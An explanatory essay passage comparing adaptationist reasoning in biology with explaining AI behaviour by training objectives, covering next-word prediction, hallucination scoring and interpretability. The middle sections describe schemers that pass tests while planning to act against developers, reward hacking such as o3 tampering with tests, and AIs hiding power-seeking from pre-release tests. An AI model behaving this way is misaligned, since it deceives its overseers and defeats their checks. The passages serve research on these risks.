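The argument about method is convincing, because nobody can call a method the best without saying what it is for. The argument about the empirical claim is weaker. Novick admits that it has the form of the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, which protects a generalisation by refusing to count the exceptions. She defends her first premise by arguing that it makes the best sense of the historical debate, in which bold general views competed. But even if one accepts that premise, at least one empirical claim seems to meet it.

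Under Godfrey-Smith's definition, empirical adaptationists hold that there are few constraints on variation. If so, development could produce almost any small change in any part of an animal, and selection would determine which changes spread. Structuralists cannot accept this, since they hold that growth makes some forms common and others rare or impossible. The disagreement is about what embryos can do, and neither side has to say which question matters most. The butterfly breeding experiments support the adaptationist claim for the sizes of two eyespots, which could be separated, but count against it for their colours, which could not.

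Novick could correctly reply that a claim about plentiful variation is not a claim about selection. But selection can shape an animal only if suitable variants arise, so a claim about what selection can achieve is always partly a claim about variation. A fully general version of the empirical claim is probably false, given the evidence about butterflies and fly wings, and it would be false even if everyone agreed that adaptation was the central question. Novick's case is better as history, since Mayr, at least, seems to have argued just as she describes.

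The philosopher Sandy Boucher disagrees with her about the value of ranking questions. Boucher's *Functionalism and structuralism in biology* (2025) replies to Novick's book *Structure and Function* (2023), which argues that neither explanation by use nor explanation by structure always takes priority. Boucher answers that one of them might still take priority in most areas of biology, which would be enough to justify a moderate general view. He compares the debate over whether species usually change gradually or in short bursts. Nobody thinks that every lineage follows one pattern, but palaeontologists can still ask which is more common.

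Novick objects that areas of biology, unlike lineages, vary too much to be counted as comparable units. Boucher replies that she counts them herself when she says that each kind of explanation takes priority in some areas. This reply fails because one clear example is enough to justify "some", whereas "most" requires counting comparable units. Boucher's version of the general claim therefore has the same problem as Orzack and Sober's.

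Boucher's main view is that adaptationism is largely a stance, a set of values and commitments that directs a scientist's attention, and that such stances can be good for science. He thinks someone who believes that adaptation is the great unsolved problem will work hard to solve it, and that this belief helped prompt Darwin's theory. Novick thinks judgements of importance do harm, and blames them for the confusion between constraints on adaptation and constraints on form. Boucher grants that this may be how the confusion arose, but says scientists and philosophers often talk past one another for other reasons.

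Boucher accepts that only detailed historical work could show whether these stances have done more good than harm. His argument from motivation doesn't settle the question, because Novick has no objection to biologists who are personally fascinated by adaptation, and fascination would make them work just as hard. Biologists who judge adaptation important go further and tell other biologists that they should care about it too. Boucher would need to show that this extra demand has helped, for example by drawing people to a neglected problem that biologists had not solved out of curiosity alone.

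## Explaining trained AI systems by their training objective

AI researchers often explain a system's behaviour by saying that training favoured it, much as an adaptationist explains a wing by saying that natural selection favoured it. A modern AI system contains billions of numbers that nobody set by hand and that are hard to interpret. Its developers did choose the measure of success used to adjust those numbers, so that measure is a natural place to start an explanation.

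### How training favours a behaviour

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that use a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its weights start random. A training program then runs it on many passages and measures its errors with a quantity called the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, the loss for that word is *−ln p*. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6.

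The program reduces the loss by gradient descent. For each weight *w*, it calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as that weight increases, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w′ = w − η × (slope of the loss)*

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the slope is −0.02 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.002. The program adjusts all the weights at once and repeats this for many passages.

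Many systems then go through reinforcement learning. The model acts, for example by writing code, and receives a score called a reward, such as the number of tests the code passed. The algorithm changes the weights to make actions followed by high reward more likely. The training objective is the loss that the algorithm tries to reduce or the reward that it tries to increase.

An explanation by training objective is a claim about the past, like the claim that moths are black because black hid them from birds. The explanation is true only if the behaviour lowered the loss or raised the reward during training, and became common for that reason. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare this approach with using aerodynamics to understand how birds fly. They point out that the training objective is one of the few parts of an AI system that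 anyone understands well, because people write it down.

### Predictions from next-word training

The best-known use of this method starts from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that such models should do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. As a precedent from biology, they pointed to Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. They also cited Gould and Lewontin to warn that explanations of this kind can mislead.

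Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given question, the probability of each possible answer is proportional to

*P(question | answer) × P(answer)*

The first term measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. Suppose the question is a coded message that the model decodes imperfectly. The correct sentence fits the message 20 times as well as a wrong sentence, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common. The model will then rate the wrong sentence five times as likely as the correct one. If the model decoded the message perfectly, the wrong sentence would have a fit of zero, and it would not matter how common it was.

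To test this, McCoy and colleagues used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13 per cent when it was a jumble of words. Its errors tended to replace the correct text with more likely text. In one case it turned "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users".

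The size of the shift mattered too. People use shifts of 1, 3 and 13 far more often than any others, and GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on each of these and less than 3 per cent on all the rest. It scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1 and 2 per cent with a shift of 2, though a shift of 2 is hardly more difficult. Sorting showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time and into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times less common in web text, 32 per cent of the time. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82 and 80 per cent, so the difficulty was not sorting backwards in itself.

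In one result that did not fit, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the sample of web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggested that GPT-4's real training text might differ from their sample. That may be right, but it is the kind of repair optimality modellers make after a failed prediction, and it needs its own evidence.

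These results also depend on more than the objective. The Bayesian argument follows from training a model to predict text, but a model would probably do better on common ciphers under almost any objective, because it would have had more practice with them. McCoy and colleagues allow for this by defining the problem a model has to solve in terms of its training task, training examples and architecture. Knowing only that GPT-4 had learned to predict the next word would not have been enough to predict which three ciphers it would manage.

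The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same sensitivity to probability. All of these models are now old, so their scores are not a guide to what AI can do today.

### What happened when training changed

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, allowed an early test of the idea on a model with a different training history, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason through problems in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their experiments on o1. It sometimes did far better than GPT-4, scoring 99.9 per cent at making acronyms from the second letters of words, where GPT-4 had scored 3 per cent.

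The effect of probability remained, however. On the cipher with a shift of 13, o1's accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It was almost perfect at making acronyms from either first or second letters, but its hidden reasoning was far longer for second letters. When the sorting task was made harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

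McCoy and colleagues concluded that both findings supported their approach. Training for reasoning explained the improvement, and training on text explained what remained of the old pattern. This is reasonable, but an explanation that uses two objectives can fit more results than an explanation that uses one. If the old pattern had vanished, they could have attributed that to the reasoning training too. Their prediction about the direction of the pattern was firmer, because the explanation could not have accounted for o1 doing better on improbable answers than on probable ones.

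Some apparent effects of training have turned out to have other causes. A test called GSM-Symbolic altered mathematics questions, in some cases by adding details meant to be irrelevant. Models' scores fell sharply, which seemed to show that they were matching patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran the test in March 2026 on three models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The fall was large only when the test included questions whose added details might have changed the answer, and much smaller when those questions were removed. The models had often made a sensible judgement about an ambiguous question.

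*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes a test that could separate reasoning from memory more cleanly. A correct answer to a famous riddle doesn't show whether a model worked out the trick or saw the answer in training, just as falling aggression in Barash's bluebirds fit two explanations. The test keeps the form of the riddle but removes the trick. For example, the model has to explain how a cowboy could ride in on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Monday. In the original riddle, Friday is the horse's name. Here it can be the day, so a model that has learned to respond to the form of a riddle will look for a trick that isn't there.

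### Why language models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues used training objectives to explain why language models confidently state false things. Their explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns next-word training. A model can learn to spell from many examples that follow a pattern, but an obscure person's birthday may appear only once in the training text, and no pattern predicts it. A model that has learned how sentences about birthdays look will still produce a date, often a wrong one.

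The second part concerns the scoring of later training and tests. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing is always at least as good. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p − (1 − p)c* on average, which is positive only if

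*p > c / (1 + c)*

With a penalty of three points, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

This is an optimality model with known payoffs, which biologists rarely have. It shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but not whether a particular model guesses for that reason, because a model might also state falsehoods through the first process alone. The two parts of the explanation predict different results if developers change only the scoring. Guesses that the old scoring encouraged should become rarer, while errors that the model cannot recognise as guesses should remain.

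### The behavioral selection model

AI safety researchers want to know what a system is trying to achieve as well as what it does, because its aims may determine how it acts in situations that training did not include. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research set out a general method for predicting what a system is trying to achieve, which they called the behavioral selection model.

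They explain an AI's behaviour in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. For example, a pattern in a cleaning robot might make it reach for any rubbish it detects. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. They call a pattern a motive if it favours actions it predicts will bring about a particular result. They use the word to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network contains a separate part corresponding to a motive.

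To predict which patterns will end up in control, they draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an AI that learns to write code, a simplified version is:

*actions → tests passed and grader's approval → reward → influence after release → long-term power*

The arrow from reward to influence represents the learning algorithm, which strengthens whatever patterns produced the rewarded actions. To estimate how strongly training favours a motive, a researcher works out which actions the motive would lead to, then follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase the motive's influence after release. In this theory, "fitness" means a pattern's tendency to cause its own selection.

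A made-up coding task illustrates the result. The task has ten tests, and two of them contain mistakes, so that only incorrect code can pass them. An AI that simply tries to write the correct code its developers want will pass eight. Three other kinds of AI can pass all ten:

| Motive | Why the AI passes all ten tests | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or selection itself | Passing tests brings reward, and reward brings influence | Keep doing whatever it expects training to reward |
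| Long-term power | A low score might lead training to change it before it can gain power | Act against its developers when it expects to succeed |
| A patchwork of proxies | It has separate habits of passing tests, pleasing graders and writing in special cases for faulty tests | Depends on which habits the new situation triggers |

Mallen and Shlegeris call the first kind fitness-seekers, the second schemers and the third kludges. On the graph, a fitness-seeker aims at reward or at influence itself, a schemer at something that influence makes possible, and a kludge at various things that lead to reward. If all three earn ten points on every such task, the reward gives none of them an advantage. The same problem arose with the frog that snaps at small dark things in a pond full of flies, but an AI's developers have more reason to worry about it, because one of these motives might lead the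 AI to try to take power from people.

Simpler systems have already learned the wrong aim in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned the same reward in training as seeking the coin, and the AI learned to run to the right instead.

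Something other than reward must therefore determine which motive develops. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other factors "implicit priors", by analogy with the starting probabilities in Bayes' rule. A single aim that applies everywhere may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of habits, but habits are quicker to compute. A schemer also has to work out that earning reward will serve its distant goal, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that this extra reasoning might weaken if training only ever required the model to pursue reward.

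Another argument for expecting schemers is that a vast number of long-term goals would lead an AI to seek power. Critics reply that the number of goals matters only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them. The objection is a good one. Counting genomes explained the symmetrical shapes in Johnston's simulations because mutations sampled genomes at random, but nobody has shown that training samples goals that way.

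Training also does not always find the motive that would get the most reward, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the AI tries. If an AI has a one in 100,000 chance of trying some trick in any attempt, and training consists of 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never tries the trick. Mallen and Shlegeris think that, for this reason, many current models finish training without learning to cheat in ways that would have been rewarded. Like an optimality model, their graph shows which options would be rewarded most, but not whether the process reached one of them.

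### Telling the motives apart

Developers test a model after training and before release, and they may retrain or discard it if they dislike what they find. This adds a second kind of selection, which can work against a motive that training rewards. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it awards itself the maximum score. An AI that cares only about its present reward should accept, while one that cares about being released should refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to reject it.

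Redwood Research concludes that if developers keep training a model until it passes such tests, they may remove the AIs that openly seek reward and keep those that seek influence or power and hide it better. A refusal is also ambiguous evidence, because an AI might refuse if it doubts that the offer is honest, and an AI with the motives its developers intended would refuse too.

Even "seeking reward" covers several motives. An AI might care about the reward for a whole task, or only about the total reward that follows its current action. When training gives a single reward at the end of the task, the two are equal, so both motives lead to the same behaviour. But Redwood Research argues that the second kind of AI might be less dangerous, because it doesn't care about its other actions and would find it very hard to seize power with a single action.

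Højmark and colleagues propose measuring this more directly by changing what a model believes. If two copies of a model acquire opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards, and their behaviour diverges to match, those beliefs are influencing what they do. The method resembles showing Barash's stuffed bluebird for the first time after the eggs were laid, since both separate two explanations that ordinary observation cannot. Changing a model's beliefs would not show whether the AI values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so the method could identify reward-seeking behaviour without distinguishing a fitness-seeker from a schemer.

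In a 2026 clarification of the theory, Mallen argued that motives that produce identical behaviour in training can produce very different behaviour later. An AI that cheats on tests because it seeks reward in general might find new and ambitious ways to get it, whereas an AI with a narrow habit of cheating on tests probably would not. Mallen compared this with how people differ in curiosity, caution and desire for status, traits that presumably all served some of their ancestors well but lead to very different lives today.

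The theory's main omission is what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which Mallen thinks could turn out to be the most important influence. It also leaves out culture. People get many of their desires from one another, and AIs that share memories or messages might similarly acquire aims after release that training never favoured. Because these exceptions are large, the theory is more useful for systems whose motives training has largely fixed than for those that can revise them.

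### Whether reward becomes the goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner had earlier objected to the common assumption that an AI trained to earn reward will want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a trained AI will not come to value its reward signal above everything else. It also argues that reward is a signal that causes the algorithm to change the network, rather than a measure of how good an outcome is. In Turner's words, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish, approaching it and putting it away, none of which has to refer to reward.

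Selection favoured eating because it helped animals reproduce, but a hungry animal doesn't need any idea of reproduction to look for food. An adaptationist explanation of hunger therefore explains why the trait spread without describing what the animal has in mind.

A common reply is that Turner's argument best fits simple learning algorithms, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn how its training works, predict what will earn reward and act accordingly. Training would then strengthen that way of choosing actions, just as it strengthens the habit of picking up rubbish. In the discussion of Turner's later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader argued that people sometimes pursue the reward signal itself, as in drug addiction, and that many more would if doing so were reliable and easy.

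Another commenter in that discussion took a middle position, suggesting that OpenAI's o3 model seemed to want to "solve the task" in some coding situations, even by tampering with the tests. That aim is closer to reward than to what the user intended, but the commenter doubted that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could. Cheating alone does not show whether an AI is seeking reward, because it may instead have learned to rewrite tests as a habit that earned reward in training. Even written reasoning that mentions reward is hard to interpret, because "reward" may just be a loose word for doing well.

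Turner's objection shows that an AI doesn't necessarily want reward just because training rewarded its behavior. Some AIs might still want reward, and the behavioral selection model includes both possibilities. A cleaning robot with Turner's rubbish-handling habits would be a kludge, while an AI that had learned to predict and pursue its score would be a fitness-seeker. Experiments on the trained system are needed to determine which of them a given training process produces.

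### Where the comparison with evolution holds and fails

Training and natural selection both build complicated behaviour by keeping what did well, and neither requires foresight. Explaining behaviour by its past success therefore makes sense in both cases, but three differences affect how well researchers can test these explanations.

An AI developer can look up the training objective, whereas a biologist who studies dung flies has to guess that selection favoured the rate of fertilising eggs and then check whether the guess works. Outsiders often cannot look up the objective. McCoy and colleagues had to infer that o1 had probably had a good deal of next-word training, because OpenAI had not published the details. Developers also shape the final product by rejecting some versions of a model and keeping others, and these decisions are not recorded in any formula. Even a fully published reward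 is only a rule for scoring actions, so someone still has to work out which behaviour scores best, as the two faulty tests in the coding example illustrate.

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection can only keep or discard them, whereas gradient descent calculates in advance which way to move every weight. Zeki Doruk Erden and Boi Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, try to preserve the analogy by treating the random starting weights as a pool of variation, from which training selects the useful patterns in a single pass without producing new variation. This captures the importance of the starting weights, but it uses "selection" loosely, since gradient descent gives weights new values instead of choosing among old ones.

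Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini complained that selection can respond only to correlations. Training with gradients does something like the experiment they said natural selection could not perform, because the gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight alone changed slightly. But it does this only for weights, and only on the training examples. If seeking reward and following a habit lead to the same actions on all of those examples, the reward contains no information about which would be better elsewhere.

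A more basic objection is that training corresponds to development, the process that turns a genome into an animal, rather than evolution. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) make this comparison in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, and they count learning during life as part of development. In their view, the evolving population consists of the algorithms that researchers publish. These algorithms vary, new papers inherit features from older ones, and some features spread while others die out. ReLU, a way of computing a unit's output, became common in this way as an older one, tanh, declined. The history of the field would then explain why a network has ReLU units, and the network's own training would explain why it answers "30" too often when counting letters.

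Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the same difference to attack a popular argument about AI risk. According to that argument, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people today often have other aims, so AIs may also abandon their training objective once they leave training. Pope answers that natural selection adjusted the genes that build the brain rather than training any person's brain directly, and that each brain then learned for itself. At a cautious two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one round of selection. People in ancestral and modern surroundings are therefore the results of separate training runs in different environments, rather than one trained system moved from one environment to another.

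This weakens the argument from evolution considerably, but some such comparisons are still useful. McCoy and colleagues compare GPT-4's errors with the human taste for sugar and fat, which was useful when such food was scarce and is harmful now that it is plentiful. Babies like sweet things from birth, so people do bring this inherited preference into new surroundings rather than learning it there. The worry about AI also doesn't depend on evolution. The coin-collecting AI learned an aim that failed outside training, and it is better evidence about AI than anything in human history, though it was a far simpler system than a modern language model.

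The main advantage of studying AI is that developers can repeat training, whereas nobody can rerun the hyena's evolution without the greeting ceremony. A developer can train two copies of a model from the same starting weights on the same examples and change only the objective. This is expensive for the largest models, but researchers can do it with smaller ones. To test the explanation of false statements, they could penalise wrong answers in one run and not in the other. If both models then guessed equally often on questions they couldn't answer, the scoring rule would not be what made them guess.

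## By-products, constraints and history in trained neural networks

Repeating training can also show where the parts of a network came from and whether the network needs them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what those parts do, usually examine only the finished network. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, the AI researcher Naomi Saphra argued that this leads them to tell just-so stories, in which they find a part that responds to something people understand, such as grammar, and conclude that the network relies on it.

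Saphra took her alternative explanations from biology. A part of a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful early in training and no longer is. It may be a side effect that was never useful, or it may have mattered only because a later part could not have developed without it.

One of her examples, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly only to one kind of picture, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers stopped such neurons from forming during training, which suggests that they don't need these neurons to recognise cats, even though the neurons' responses make them seem necessary.

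Disabling part of a trained network is a stronger test than observing it, but it can also mislead. If a model's French gets worse when someone disables a neuron, the reason may be that the neuron interacts with many other parts. Yeast's proton pump also stops working without Vma11, but that doesn't show that adding Vma11 ever improved the pump.

Saphra proposes saving copies of a network during training and repeating the analysis on several of them. Her own group needed to do this after finding that text classifiers trained from different random starts fell into clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. One cluster might just have been an earlier stage of another. The saved copies showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, though some others moved to a better cluster.

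She doesn't claim that every question needs this treatment. Researchers can establish what a neuron responds to without knowing its history, and a claim about causes needs an experiment as well as observation. The approach is also hard to apply because companies rarely release copies of a model from the middle of training, and almost never release more than one training run of a large model.

### Attention heads that track grammar

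Most language models are transformers, networks that represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. Parts called attention heads update each list with information from other words, and each head assigns a weight to every word it draws on. In BERT, an early model that learned by filling in hidden words, some heads put most of their weight on words with a particular grammatical link, such as the link between a verb and its object. In 2019 researchers found that removing these heads from a trained model harmed its performance more than removing others, which suggests that BERT used them for grammar.

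Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They first compared 25 trained models that had started from different random weights. For each model, they measured how closely the attention heads followed grammar, how well the model filled in missing words, and how often it preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair. They found no clear relationship between the first measure and either of the other two.

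This is weaker evidence against the heads than it looks. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* acknowledges that the random differences between the models may have been too small to affect their behaviour. If so, comparing the models would be a poor way to find out whether they need the heads.

The team then followed three new models through training. The heads abruptly began to follow grammar about 20,000 steps in, and the loss fell steeply. Scores on the sentence pairs jumped just after the heads had levelled off. The heads' behaviour therefore can't be a result of the ability the test measures, though some third change could have produced both.

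To find out whether the heads mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

*loss = word-prediction loss + λ × (attention to grammatically linked words)*

A positive *λ* penalises the attention and a negative *λ* rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Attention to grammatical links | Word-prediction loss | Sentence pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
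| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing this kind of attention prevented the jump in grammatical ability, which is the best evidence that the ability depends on it. The dependence is only partial, because the suppressed models kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary models' advantage over the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The penalty also discouraged every head from using grammatically linked words, so the experiment can't show that the model needed specialised heads.

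Promoting the attention made the heads and the grammatical ability appear earlier, but the models ended up much worse at filling in words. Some of that decline was to be expected, since the models were being trained on two objectives at once.

Brief suppression had a more surprising effect. Models that could not use grammatical links began to learn some other strategy after about 6,000 steps. If the team lifted the penalty before then, the heads still formed and the model did slightly better than an ordinary one, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If they lifted it much later, the sharp rise never occurred. Models did worst when the team lifted the penalty while the other strategy was developing. All these models finished training on the same objective, so the objective alone can't explain their differences.

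Biologists would call this an experiment on development, like treating salamander limbs with colchicine, because it altered how individual networks grew and involved no population or inheritance. It still shows whether the later ability would have appeared without the earlier structure, which biologists can rarely test for an extinct ancestor.

In the Quanta interview, Saphra described later work that again compares many training runs and finds correlations between networks' structure and how they handle new inputs. Such a correlation is much better evidence than a single network can provide. However, the absence of a correlation does not show that a feature is unimportant, since the 25 BERT models showed none for a feature that turned out to matter.

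### Why networks learn simple functions first

Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of brief suppression to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules for turning inputs into outputs before complex ones. If a simple strategy works fairly well early on, it can keep the network from learning a better one. Saphra had met this problem as a student, when she trained networks on untidy social media text. She found that starting with an easy task, such as tidy newspaper text, does harm at larger scales.

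Part of the explanation may be the one that Johnston and colleagues gave for symmetrical proteins, that many more settings produce a simple result than a complex one. A very small network shows how this works. Suppose that a single unit has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if

*ax + by + c > 0*

and 0 otherwise. If each of *a*, *b* and *c* can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them make the unit output 0 whatever the inputs are, and four make it always output 1. Eleven other functions, such as "both inputs are 1", have one setting each. Someone who picked the settings at random would get a unit that ignores its inputs 16 times out of 27.

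The network cannot compute "exactly one input is 1" at any setting, even with larger or more precise weights. This is a limit, whereas the preference for constant outputs is only a bias. A second layer of units would remove the limit, so the limit is specific to this architecture.

Training a neural network is only loosely comparable to mutation, because it follows the slope of the loss after a random start instead of sampling parameter settings at random. A network may learn a simple pattern first because the pattern applies to many examples and so lowers the loss fastest, even if few settings produce it. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of short word sequences. This could be because learning those sequences lowers the loss fastest or because many settings produce that behavior.

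The bias towards simplicity also varies during training. In BERT, measures of complexity fell for most of training but rose between the appearance of the grammar heads and the jump in grammatical ability. The bias matters most when two functions fit the training examples equally well. Running to the right and seeking the coin both fit the coin-collecting AI's training examples, and running to the right is arguably the simpler rule.

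### Explanations that also fit random networks

Claims about what a network has learned need a comparison with an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for a widely used method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The method trains a smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. The description scores well if a model can use it to tell which words activate the feature.

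Heap and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to about seven billion weights, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models. The scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers each time a word occurred, so high scores were not automatic.

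A random network still passes on differences between the words it receives. A feature that is active only on the word "football" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about football. Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also larger for the smallest models. The result therefore shows that a good score is poor evidence that training produced the features, but not that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

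Pavlidis and colleagues had found the same weakness in genome scans, where researchers could tell sensible adaptive stories even about genomes simulated without selection. The random copies of the network provide a baseline for what the architecture and the text can produce without learning. They are not a close counterpart to genetic drift, because drift gradually alters a working organism and the random copies had never worked.

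### Attention sinks

Many attention heads in large language models put most of their weight on the first token of the text, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and the first is often just a marker for the start.) In the largest model of Meta's Llama 3.1 family, nearly 80 per cent of all attention goes to the first token in a typical prompt. So much attention to such an uninformative token is odd in a well-trained network, and researchers disagree about whether the sink is useful or a by-product of the architecture.

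A head gives each token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights by a rule called softmax:

*weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))*

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' "values", which are lists of numbers. The weights always add up to one, so the head has to average something even when no token is relevant. If the first of ten tokens scores 5 and the others score 0, the first gets 94 per cent of the weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. If they are near zero, the head adds almost nothing, so the sink effectively switches the head off.

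Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks are useful. They first infer that sinks must do something important because they are widespread and nobody designed them. Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of inference, and the hyena's greeting ceremony shows how weak it is, but Barbero and colleagues go on to test their conclusion.

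"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" proposes that attention sinks, in which heads put much of their attention on the first token, limit how much information mixes between tokens. Each layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens could become too alike to be useful. In Google's Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a sentence disturbed the other tokens much more when the researchers removed the start marker, which also removed the sink. If the proposal is right, larger models should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink was 46 per cent in the smallest model, 73 per cent in the middle one and 78 per cent in the largest.

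Another of their results is less convincing. Small models trained only on text that began with the start marker had a loss of 7.56 without it, compared with 2.69 with it, but they may simply have been brittle because their training never included text without the marker. In models trained with other arrangements of the text, the share of heads with a sink ranged from 28 to 91 per cent while the loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70, so within that range having more sinks made almost no difference to the loss.

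Direct evidence also supports the by-product view. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) shows that training a softmax tends to concentrate its weights, so attention sinks could arise from softmax training. Models that take in both images and text can have a second sink in the image. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), removing that sink sends its attention to the text sink and leaves the answers nearly unchanged.

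The most informative experiments gave networks another way to switch a head off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1, to each head's output. The average attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the models predicted text better. Networks with gates therefore don't need sinks, but sinks may still be useful in networks without gates, since the gate may serve the same function.

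Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, separated these possibilities by testing several kinds of gate in models with seven billion weights. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Gate | Share of sinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per head, responding to the text so far | 6.4% | 10.1 |
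| One per head, fixed after training | 41.3% | 10.1 |

Only the responsive gate removed attention sinks, which is good evidence that sinks act as makeshift gates. A sink allows a head to be switched on for one word and off for the next, which a fixed gate can't do. If sinks were merely a side effect of softmax training, it would be hard to explain why only the responsive gate removed them.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for some tasks a softmax network has no alternative. In one such task, a head must output the average of the preceding words when it meets a trigger word, and zero at every other word. The argument for a single layer is roughly this:

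1. At an ordinary word the output must be zero, although the weights add up to one.
2. If much of the weight fell on words with content, the output could be zero only if the head gave those words values near zero.
3. At the trigger word, the head needs those same values to compute the average.
4. So at ordinary words nearly all the weight must go to the first token, which has no content.

For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in some layer. Attention whose weights need not add up to one can do the task without a sink. Barbero and colleagues had found a head in Gemma 7B that does roughly this kind of task. It responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker.

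The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about why the sink arises and the other about what it does. Softmax explains why an attention head needs somewhere to put unwanted weight, and the sink then switches the head off. Similarly, the pendentives of St Mark's were unavoidable once the builders had chosen to set a dome on arches, but they also hold the dome up.

Engineers have begun to build the missing off switch into attention heads. OpenAI's gpt-oss model adds an extra term to the softmax denominator, so that a head's weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. Wang (2026) found in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that this lowered the loss by 0.019 in a model with ten million parameters and by 0.005 in one with 124 million. These gains are small, so the makeshift switch that models learn without the extra term seems to work nearly as well.

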